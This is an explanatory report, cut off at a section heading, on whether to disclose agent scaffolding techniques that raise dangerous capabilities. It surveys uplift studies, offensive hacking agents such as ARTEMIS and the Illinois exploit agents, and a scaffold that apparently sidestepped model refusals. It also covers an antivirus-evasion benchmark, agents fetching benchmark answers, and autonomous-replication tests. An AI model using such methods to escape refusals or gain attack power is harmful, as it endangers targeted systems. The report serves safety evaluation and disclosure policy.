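# Disclosing scaffolding techniques that raise the dangerous capabilities of AI agents

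## What is a scaffolding technique, and what are the ways of disclosing one?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act. On its own, the model only takes in and produces text. The software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, feeds the results back and determines when to stop. A scaffolding technique is a way of designing that software so that the same model can do more.

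Anyone with access to a model can work on such techniques, and a design that makes an agent better at ordinary programming may also make it better at breaking into computers. So someone outside the AI companies can end up with a method that makes an existing model more dangerous. The question is whether they should report it privately to an AI lab, a body that tests models, or a government before publishing it.

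### The parts of an agent

An agent has five basic parts. The model does the reasoning. The prompt is the text the model receives: the task and standing instructions on how to do it. Tools are the actions the agent can take, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a program. Memory is whatever the scaffold stores between calls to the model. The control loop connects these parts. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, describe the loop in its simplest form: the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result and repeats. Larger scaffolds do more. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi list eight functions in all, including limits on what the agent can reach, rules on which actions need a person's approval, and checks on the finished work.

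*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the arrangement to a sum, model plus harness, and likens the harness to a horse's, which guides the animal's power in a productive direction. The code need not be long. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one, mini-SWE-agent, whose scaffold is 100 lines of Python. At the other end is Claude Code, a commercial product with its own interface, permission system and plugins. Some writers keep "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product, but in practice the two words are near-synonyms. (An "evaluation harness" is something else: the program that sets an agent test tasks.)

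### One task, two scaffolds

In March 2026, Anthropic published a comparison in which an engineer there gave the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 the same one-sentence request twice. The request was to build a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the finished games.

The first run used a single agent. A simple scaffold like this gives the model the request and a list of tools. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, such as one to create a file, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished. The resulting program looked right at first, but in play mode the characters appeared on the screen and nothing responded to the controls, because the code linking the characters to the running game was broken.

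The second run used three agents, each with different instructions. A planner turned the one sentence into a specification of 16 features, spread over ten rounds. A generator wrote the code, one feature at a time. An evaluator opened the running program in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and failed the round if it fell below the threshold on any criterion. Before each round, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished, and one round on the level editor had 27 criteria. This time the engineer could move a character and play, until the character reached a wall too high to jump.

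The written record matters because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and it tends to lose track of the work as that window fills on a long job. Anthropic's three agents therefore communicated through files, each reading what another had left. *Long-running Agents*, by the software engineer Osmani, describes a simpler version in which one file holds the plan and another holds progress notes, like a lab notebook. Each new agent remembers nothing, so it reads both files before it starts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 describes similar notes inside Codex, the company's coding agent.

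Agents that grade their own output tend to praise it, so Anthropic's engineer assigned the grading to a separate evaluator. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway. The engineer read the evaluator's logs and rewrote its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable.

Gertler and colleagues report that the run that produced the broken game took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the run that produced the working one took six hours and cost $200. The comparison is a poor test of design alone, since the second run also cost over twenty times as much. Still, nobody retrained the model. The second scaffold consisted of a division of labour, some files and carefully worded instructions, and a person could explain the gist of it in a paragraph.

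Techniques of this kind also become less useful as models improve. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into rounds, because the newer model could keep a long build coherent without them, and cut the evaluator back to a single pass at the end. On tasks that the new model handled well alone, the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense. A scaffold that is impressive today may do little for the next model, which is relevant when someone proposes withholding one temporarily.

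### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and software flaws

People often discuss scaffolds together with jailbreaks, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines as adversarial prompts that get around a model's training to refuse and draw out harmful help. A scaffold makes the model more capable and need not bypass any safeguard. Refusals and the lab's filters can still block an attacker who has an excellent scaffold. The attacker would then also need a jailbreak, or else an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run out of the maker's sight. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. A scaffold that works by dividing up tasks well contains no bug to fix, although a lab might learn to recognise people using it for harm.

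Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training, usually on far less data than the original training and often to bring out a particular skill. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed fine-tuning and scaffolding along with prompting, tools and ways of choosing among several answers. They estimated that fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the computation used in the original training run. The scaffolds whose computation they could estimate needed no training, but they can use much more computation at run time. One agent design used about 80 times as much as ordinary prompting on a programming test.

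Disclosing a scaffolding technique is different from disclosing a software flaw that an agent finds. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an account of that model's release, the model discovered and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities during OpenAI's testing, and OpenAI disclosed both to the maintainers of the software. The maintainers were the obvious recipients, and a patch can close each flaw. A scaffold that helps agents find flaws has no maintainer to notify, and agents can still use it to find flaws in other programs after the first ones are patched.

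### Why outsiders can find them

Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost $50 million, which few organisations can spend. Building a scaffold takes access to a model and some programming, and Osmani reckons a person can put together a working long-running agent in an evening. Davidson and colleagues concluded early on, when considering governance, that a much wider range of people could extend the abilities of leading models, possibly in ways nobody had anticipated.

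A scaffold may also work with more than one company's model. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* notes that some products are closely fitted to their provider's models, while others let the user plug in any model. A technique found using one lab's model may therefore also concern its competitors and the makers of open-weight models.

### Why labs and evaluators care

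A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a reporting system, takes its definition from a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the search for vulnerabilities, and letting AI systems evade human control through deception. Many of the 66 experts interviewed for the proposal complained that definitions like this are too vague.

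The labs have also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

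OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model of "High" capability, and also during development for a model that reaches "Critical". GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that Astra can find unknown flaws and devise new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The rating therefore already covers what the model can do with good tools. If a lab tests a model with poor tools, it may rate the model too low. If somebody builds better tools after the release, the rating can become outdated even though the model hasn't changed.

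That is why evaluators work on elicitation, which means getting the best performance on a task out of an existing model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's model-testing body, the AI Security Institute, lists several methods: careful prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another. The institute warns that without such methods, testers may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve.

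Guidelines that METR, a non-profit evaluator, published in March 2024 call on testers to use the best scaffold and tools available, then sort the failures that remain. Testers should fix or discount superficial failures, such as an agent submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. If a failure has no obvious fix, they may count it as a real limit after a good-faith effort to fix it. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team tries to improve it anyway. An outsider who finds a better scaffold does the same work as the second team without being asked, and may show that the scaffold caused a failure the testers had counted as a real limit.

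Labs acknowledge the problem. OpenAI's framework treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes this line and objects that the whole point of testing is to find an upper bound. That objection seems right, because a lab needs to know how bad things could get, and a single round of tests cannot settle that. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures start at a lower capability level than the one testers consider hazardous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider's framework 25% for its explanation of how it allows for later enhancements, and asked for more detail on the forecasting behind the buffer.

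Outside discoveries also affect what counts as an adequate test. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Once a strong scaffold is public, likely misusers have access to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment after deployment and lists external research among its sources. In principle, a finder's result is the kind of evidence that should reopen an assessment.

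### The finder's options

Computer security has a word, finder, for whoever discovers a flaw and must decide whom to tell. For scaffolds the difficult case is the finder outside the lab that made the model, who could do any of the following:

- Publish everything at once, including the code and the prompts. Security researchers call this full disclosure. Defenders and attackers get the technique on the same day.
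- Publish the results and withhold the method. Readers learn that a model can do more than its maker reported. They also learn that there is something to look for, and where the core idea fits in a sentence, a hint may be enough.
- Tell someone who can act on it, and publish later. This is coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of silence is an embargo. The recipient might be the lab, an evaluator, a government body or a clearinghouse, which takes in reports and passes them to everyone affected.
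- Share it only with vetted people, such as security teams who would use it to test their own systems.
- Keep it as a trade secret and build a business on it. Gertler and colleagues note that vendors may treat the design of a harness as proprietary.
- Say nothing to anyone. The technique does not spread, at least not from this finder, but the lab's assessment stays wrong and somebody else may find the same thing.

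A finder can combine these, for instance by briefing a lab in private, publishing the scores a month later and never releasing the code. The choice of recipient matters too, because a lab can restrict only its own models. Two proposals address this, though neither centres on scaffolds. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* covers AI flaws in general and describes how people repeatedly report a flaw that affects many companies to just one of them. Its reporting tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to send a single report to every organisation concerned, though only a few had agreed to receive reports when it launched in July 2026. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would alert all affected labs and the relevant government bodies together, under a limited embargo.

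Whether to report a technique privately first depends partly on its uplift, meaning how much more it lets an attacker do than the tools already available. It also depends on whether the recipient can act usefully on the warning, how soon someone else will find the same technique, and what defenders lose by waiting. The finder may be unable to judge some of these factors well. METR expected labs to have significantly better agents than the baseline ones it published, and when a lab keeps its best scaffolds private, an outsider can't tell whether a discovery is new.

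## How much does a better scaffold raise what a model can do?

Researchers have measured uplift more than anything else a finder has to weigh. They usually run the same model on the same tasks in two scaffolds and compare the share of tasks it solves in each. For ordinary programming, recent results suggest that switching from one competent scaffold to another usually changes that share by a few percentage points, about as much as rerunning the same scaffold does. The gains look larger for long, specialised tasks such as breaking into a real network, but far fewer people have measured them.

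### The first estimates

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues compared techniques by converting each gain into the extra training computation that would have achieved the same thing. They needed a common measure because researchers had tested each technique on a different benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, and ten points on a maths test may represent a very different amount of progress from ten points on a knowledge quiz. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with the technique, and C′ is the estimated computation needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as training the model with five times the computation.

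Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The AI Security Institute similarly writes that elicitation can match a five- to twenty-fold increase in training computation. The survey mostly covers techniques other than scaffolding, such as fine-tuning and prompting, so its range isn't a measure of what scaffolds add. The survey's summary has three entries for scaffolding, two of which have no figure because there was too little data. The third entry is for agents, and its figure comes from LATS, an agent that searches through many possible sequences of actions. On a set of short programming problems, LATS running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 beat the newer GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computation to train, so the gain was above 10.

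LATS also shows how unreliable the unit can be. On a question-answering test, it scored 71 and a simpler agent scored 32, a difference of 39 points. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points on that test, so if ten times the training adds 15 points, 39 points correspond to 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the training. Davidson and colleagues based this estimate on only two data points and called it very uncertain. A high figure can also mean that extra training does little for the task. The ratio is meaningless when the model can't do the task at all without a scaffold, as often happens with agent work.

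METR took a more direct approach in March 2024, using 195 fairly easy tasks for agents, from repairing a server to answering hard science questions. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the number of tokens a model reads and writes largely determines what a run costs.) In a simple scaffold with two tools, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions solved about 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% in the same scaffold, and METR estimated that OpenAI's further training added 26 percentage points.

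METR then added tools to the scaffold, reworked the prompts and had a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for agent work.

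METR gave reasons to doubt both numbers. It had spent only a day or two getting the raw model to perform, which may have inflated the 26-point figure. The eight-point figure may be too low, since METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried. Its tasks were also mostly harmless, and developers have probably done less to optimise their models for dangerous work, so outsiders may be able to improve performance more on dangerous tasks.

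### General-purpose scaffolds in 2026

The pattern has largely held for models much newer than GPT-4. People had doubted METR's later measurements because it tests models in its own plain scaffolds, while Anthropic and OpenAI have put years of work into Claude Code and Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) checked whether the doubt was justified. METR ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a bare loop of acting and observing. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent can complete with a given reliability.

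Neither commercial product, Claude Code or Codex, did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR resampled its data many times to see how far chance could explain the result. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also checked the worst failures for technical faults, and gave Claude Code four times the original allowance of 8 million tokens, which barely changed the estimate. The comparison is limited because both products are designed for a person to check in from time to time. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

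*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three open-source scaffolds, using two models, on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference could be distinguished from chance, and only barely. Token use varied much more, with the least efficient scaffold using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the most efficient.

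Even 8 points might be luck, because a model doesn't solve the same tasks every time. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) added a control that earlier comparisons lacked by running the same model in the same scaffold again to measure how much the results varied by chance. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line scaffold, on a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the model in the same scaffold. The tasks that only one scaffold passed in the first run were not the ones that it alone passed in the second.

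No scaffold was consistently best. Each of the three scaffolds led on two of the seven models, and two tied on the remaining model. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, although Claude Code sends the model a long set of instructions at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends very little.

Some pairings of scaffold and model were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently in part because it did not continue replies that had been cut short. With a DeepSeek model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

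### Scaffolds built for hacking

The strongest evidence that a scaffold can matter comes from a test on a live network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals to look for weaknesses in a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. They gave several AI agents the same job, including one running in their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model sends out other copies of the model with instructions written for each subtask, and a separate module checks their findings. More serious and technically difficult findings scored higher.

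The better of two ARTEMIS configurations, which mixed models from three companies, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 submissions were valid. The other configuration better shows the effect of the scaffold, because it used only GPT-5, which Lin and colleagues also ran in two existing scaffolds. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler research agent. It beat five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two when run in Codex and none when run in CyAgent.

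The same scaffold barely helped on Cybench, a set of 40 self-contained hacking puzzles. GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap of about one puzzle, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They explain that ARTEMIS helps the model plan and keep working across many machines over many hours, but gives it no new knowledge of security. Solving a single puzzle takes little of that planning and persistence. A lab that tested ARTEMIS only on these puzzles would have concluded that it was harmless.

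Part of the difference on the real network came from how long each agent worked. Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked through all ten hours that counted. This is an effect of the scaffold even if ARTEMIS gained only by using more computation, because the other scaffolds had no way to use the extra time, and enabling a model to do so is a large part of what a scaffold for long jobs is for.

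Refusals also complicate the comparison. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task and scored nothing, while ARTEMIS got no refusals from the same underlying models. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the design of the scaffold and its prompts. A scaffold need not bypass any safeguard, but this one seems to have done so as a side effect. Some of its advantage over those two agents therefore comes from avoiding refusals rather than from greater ability.

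In November 2026, *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues) found no such advantage for any scaffold. The benchmark measures whether an agent can produce a program that runs on a Windows computer without the installed security software stopping it. Each condition had 18 runs, one for every combination of six security products and three test programs. The agents normally received a file of specialist knowledge, and a separate comparison tested them without it.

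| Successful runs out of 18 | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with knowledge file | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Code, with knowledge file | 15 | 17 |
| OpenCode, with knowledge file | 15 | 16 |
| Codex, without knowledge file | 9 | 13 |

All three scaffolds here are general coding products, so the result fits what Liu and Han found for ordinary programming. It doesn't tell us how a scaffold designed for this task would do. Eighteen runs may also be too few to detect a moderate effect. The knowledge file made a much bigger difference, though whether that counts as a scaffold effect depends partly on the definition. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed results from a public leaderboard for agents, count pre-written guidance documents as part of a scaffold. For disclosure, the size of the effect matters more than the label, because a finder who has written such a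 file may hold something more useful to an attacker than a clever control loop.

### Why reported gains run high

The easiest way to show a large improvement from a scaffold is to compare it with a weak baseline. In METR's 2024 tests, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold with the same model, so a better scaffold measured against either of them would have shown a larger improvement. Google's Project Naptime reported that same year that models given better tools and more room to reason scored much higher on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, than the benchmark's makers had found. This shows how far the original test underestimated the models, but not that Naptime would have beaten another good scaffold.

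Sometimes a faulty setup makes the baseline score too low. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. METR had to re-score correct answers from the commercial scaffolds because its scoring code had rejected them for stray spaces or line breaks.

Extra attempts can also look like better design. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small budget and no outside help. They tested an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. Eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost under $36, raised performance by more than 40% relative to the baseline.

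That result should worry anyone setting safety thresholds, but scaffolding accounts for only part of it. Wei and colleagues tried five kinds of change: more attempts, longer attempts, rewriting the prompt after each failure, further training on the agent's own successes, and having the model redesign its own workflow. Rewriting the prompt worked best. The baseline success rate of 0.58 is for one attempt per puzzle, whereas the largest gains were measured by counting a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded.

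Allowing repeated attempts can raise an agent's score without improving the agent. Suppose an agent solves a puzzle in 3 out of 12 tries, for a single-attempt score of 25%. The chance that five of those tries, drawn at random, include at least one success is 1 − C(9,5)/C(12,5), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. That comes to 84%. Whether an attacker benefits depends on the target. An attacker can make unlimited tries on a copied file, but a login page may lock the account after a few.

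More tokens have a similar effect within a single attempt. The institute (AISI) found that its agents solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. It could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution to performance from the model's. To support a claim of uplift, evaluators should therefore compare both scaffolds at the same budget, and preferably at several, since one scaffold may level off at a budget where the other continues to improve.

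Hints in a prompt are harder to spot. Lin and colleagues picked four weaknesses that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then had it try again with varying amounts of information about each. It found all four at least once. It hadn't known where to look, and a prompt can supply that information. If a finder has tuned a prompt on the same tasks that appear in the results, some of the answers may have leaked into it. Agents can also find the answers themselves. Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the official fix for the bug it was supposed to repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs and disabled web access.

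Small numbers of trials also make scaffolds hard to compare. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of a dozen points between two scaffolds only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. The ARTEMIS result is fragile by this standard, because Lin and colleagues report one scored run per configuration on one network. The network's defenders also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues say the sample is too small for statistical tests. Still, the gap between 19.4 and 53.2 is large and the explanation for it is plausible, so I'd treat the result as decent evidence that a specialised scaffold can matter, though it is poor evidence of how much.

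### Which tasks and models benefit

Gundlach and colleagues looked at 18 models on a range of benchmarks, typically comparing a scaffold built for the benchmark with one general-purpose scaffold. Most of the specialised scaffolds raised average accuracy. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the specialised scaffold made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a test of general assistant work, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others.

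The most striking differences were in cost. In the best cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a scaffold would cut the price by as much as roughly two years of progress. They warn that the figures depend on the general scaffold they used for comparison, and that the specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere.

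These findings are compatible with Liu and Han's. They compared three mature products on the kind of work all three were made for, which left little room for success rates to differ. Costs also varied in their tests, by under 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another. Cost should matter to an attacker because a scaffold that solves no new tasks but does the old ones at a hundredth of the price lets the same budget cover a hundred times as many targets. Studies that report only success rates don't measure this form of uplift.

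Whether weak or strong models gain more depends on what the scaffold supplies. Some scaffolds make up for a model's shortcoming. Liu and Han cite a memory-management package that nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could take in only 20,000 tokens at once. They also cite a study in which capable models did just as well with only a command line. In BypassGym, the weaker of the two models lost more when Yuan and colleagues removed the knowledge file.

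Other scaffolds need a more capable model. Davidson and colleagues noted that many techniques start to work only once a model is large enough, and AISI's comparisons suggest that models differ in how well they can use a very large token budget. A scaffold that coordinates copies of a model over ten hours is of little use if each copy can stay on task for only ten minutes. A finder who sees no gain from a scaffold today could therefore see one with the next model.

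### How long an advantage lasts

Models improve fast enough to overtake the gains from many scaffolds. In late 2023, models completed 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, and the figure later reached 50%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). No scaffold comparison with a sound baseline has shown a rise of that size on a broad set of tasks.

Lin and colleagues' results include a small example of a newer model making up for an older scaffold. On the Cybench puzzles, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 55% in the old CyAgent scaffold, more than GPT-5 solved in ARTEMIS. More recently, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, which take a human up to 12 hours. The models did this in a simple scaffold, with each attempt capped at 2.5 million tokens, so a better scaffold could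 raise their success rate on those tasks very little.

That ceiling comes from the test, however, and harder targets exist. The ARTEMIS results suggest that scaffolds may keep helping with tasks at the limit of what models can do, even as they stop helping with easier ones. The Trends Report apparently reaches a similar conclusion, since *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade association techUK, reports that scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues also expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, though they concede that future models might build the tools they need as they work. They had too little data over time to measure how quickly any scaffold's advantage fades, and none of the other comparisons follows one scaffold across several generations of models.

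The evidence therefore supports only a rough prediction of how long a scaffold's advantage will last. A scaffold that compensates for a model's poor memory or planning may well become redundant within a release or two, as part of Anthropic's game-building scaffold did, while one that supplies specialist knowledge or makes attacks much cheaper may stay useful for longer. Even after a newer model makes a scaffold redundant, people who have downloaded an older open-weight model can keep using it with the scaffold indefinitely, which matters most to attackers whom the labs have shut out of their newest models.

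## What have people who built such scaffolds done with them?

Four builders of agents with dangerous abilities have publicly documented what they released, what they withheld and why. They are a research group at the University of Illinois, the evaluator ARC Evals, the security company AISLE and the security engineer Niels Provos. ARC Evals and the Illinois group, who published in 2023 and 2024, withheld important parts of their work. AISLE and Provos both released working tools in 2026. Only the Illinois group describes reporting a technique to an AI lab before publication, and the only response it mentions is a request for secrecy.

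### ARC Evals' redactions

In 2023, ARC Evals, now called METR, wanted to know how close AI agents were to surviving without human help, by making money, obtaining computing power, copying themselves to new machines and coping with whatever they met there. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four simple agents and the 12 tasks they attempted. These included looking something up on Wikipedia and stealing a student's password with a fake email, with a member of staff simulating the student's replies. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues took limited comfort from this, because they expected fine-tuning to produce much better agents from the same models and couldn't rule out that the next generation would succeed.

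ARC Evals published the method and the results but removed the complete transcripts of the agents' runs and its more detailed notes on what the agents did well and badly. Someone trying to improve an agent would want that material because it records where the agents got stuck.

ARC Evals guessed that fuller publication would have reduced risk on balance and done relatively little to advance dangerous capabilities, though its staff disagreed among themselves. It cited an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for the reasons. It also guessed that most of the people with a stake in the matter would have approved. It redacted the material anyway, because some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns, there had been little public debate and its own analysis was at an early stage.

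Safety researchers could ask ARC Evals for access to the redacted material, and the group planned to share some of it with AI labs and policymakers. It already had public partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. It also left open publishing what it had redacted if the risk later looked minimal.

ARC Evals had some reason for caution. Some months earlier, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the safety document that accompanied the model, had described ARC Evals' tests. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote the early open-source agent Auto-GPT, told ARC Evals that this description had inspired him. ARC Evals thought somebody would soon have built a similar project anyway, and noted that the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, had started independently before ARC Evals published anything. Redacting transcripts could not have prevented Auto-GPT, since a description of the tests was enough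 to give Richards the idea.

Thomas Broadley, an outsider, soon repeated much of the work. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* (2023) describes how he built a GPT-4 agent that could run commands and use a web browser, and ran it on a laptop. The agent completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed and also set up a Bitcoin wallet. It did worse on one task, installing a language model on a rented server, which one of ARC Evals' agents had partly completed. Broadley spent two or three hours improving the prompt.

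Broadley then faced the same decision and asked readers whether to release the code. It used only what was already online, but Broadley did not want to advance the state of the art by accident. One reader recommended publishing the tests and keeping the agent private. Another thought that so many start-ups were promoting agents that one more would attract little attention. A third warned of the "unilateralist's curse", in which something that many people could each release on their own comes out as soon as the most optimistic of them thinks it is safe. The agent, a reproduction of METR's work, eventually became public as part of METR's task workbench, although METR had redacted its own transcripts.

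### The Illinois hacking agents

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could break into software through flaws that were public but that many users had not yet patched. They collected 15 such flaws, nearly all from the CVE database, a public catalogue of software flaws. They set up the vulnerable programs in an isolated environment and ran GPT-4 in a 91-line scaffold, which gave it a web browser, web search, a terminal and a code interpreter. The 1,056-token prompt urged the model to be creative, try different approaches and not give up.

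Given the catalogue's description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%). A flaw counted as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Single attempts worked 40% of the time. A run cost $3.52 on average, so a successful exploit cost $8.80 ($3.52 ÷ 0.40). Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none of the flaws. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited one of the 15 (7%).

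Fang and colleagues withheld the prompt from the public version "for ethical reasons" and offered to provide it on request. In their ethics statement, they wrote that they had told OpenAI about the findings before publication, and that OpenAI had "explicitly requested" that they not release the prompts to the broader public. They added that other machine-learning and security researchers also leave out sensitive details.

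The result attracted press coverage and an objection from the security researcher Chris Rohlf. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and linked from the official entry for the flaw. Because the agent could search the web, Rohlf suspected that it had looked up these exploits and adapted them. That would still be useful automation, but it would be much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could work out an attack for itself. Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, and it failed for lack of a detail that the public exploits contained. (This seems to have been a test of the model alone, without an agent scaffold.)

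Nobody outside the group could settle the question, because Fang and colleagues had released no prompts, code or output. The fall to 7% doesn't settle it either. The group took it as a sign that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting one, but an agent that relied on ready-made exploits would also do badly without a description, since it wouldn't know which exploit to look for. Another of their results fits Rohlf's suspicion slightly better. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. An agent skilled at exploiting flaws might have managed more, though five cases are very few.

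Fang and colleagues noted that their agent seemed to do much better than one that Google DeepMind researchers had recently tested. They found the difference hard to understand because the DeepMind researchers had not released the details of their agent. They guessed that most of the difference came from the prompt, though they withheld their own prompt from their paper.

A follow-up from the same group, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), answered part of the objection. The researchers gave their agents no description of the flaw and checked by hand that the agents did not search for it online. One agent explored the target website and planned the attack. A second chose which of six specialist agents to use and passed on information from earlier attempts. Most of the specialists focused on one type of flaw or one tool, and each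 had five or six documents about its subject.

On 14 recent web flaws, this team of agents succeeded in 18% of single attempts, 4.3 times the rate of a single GPT-4 agent. That implies the single agent succeeded about 4% of the time. With five attempts per flaw, the team exploited 42% of the flaws and its advantage shrank to a factor of 2.0. The paper's summary gives the larger multiple, but an attacker who can try repeatedly gains only the smaller one. Even so, doubling the success rate with the same model is a much bigger effect than most of the comparisons of coding scaffolds have found.

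Zhu and colleagues reported their findings through OpenAI's disclosure programme. They withheld their code and prompts because OpenAI had asked them to keep the agents confidential, but they published the design and the effect of removing each part. Without the planning structure, for example, the success rate on single attempts was 13 times lower. An imitator would have to write the prompts but would know which parts were worth building. Neither paper mentions any safeguard that OpenAI added after hearing from the group, or an end date for the confidentiality.

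### AISLE's transcripts and scanner

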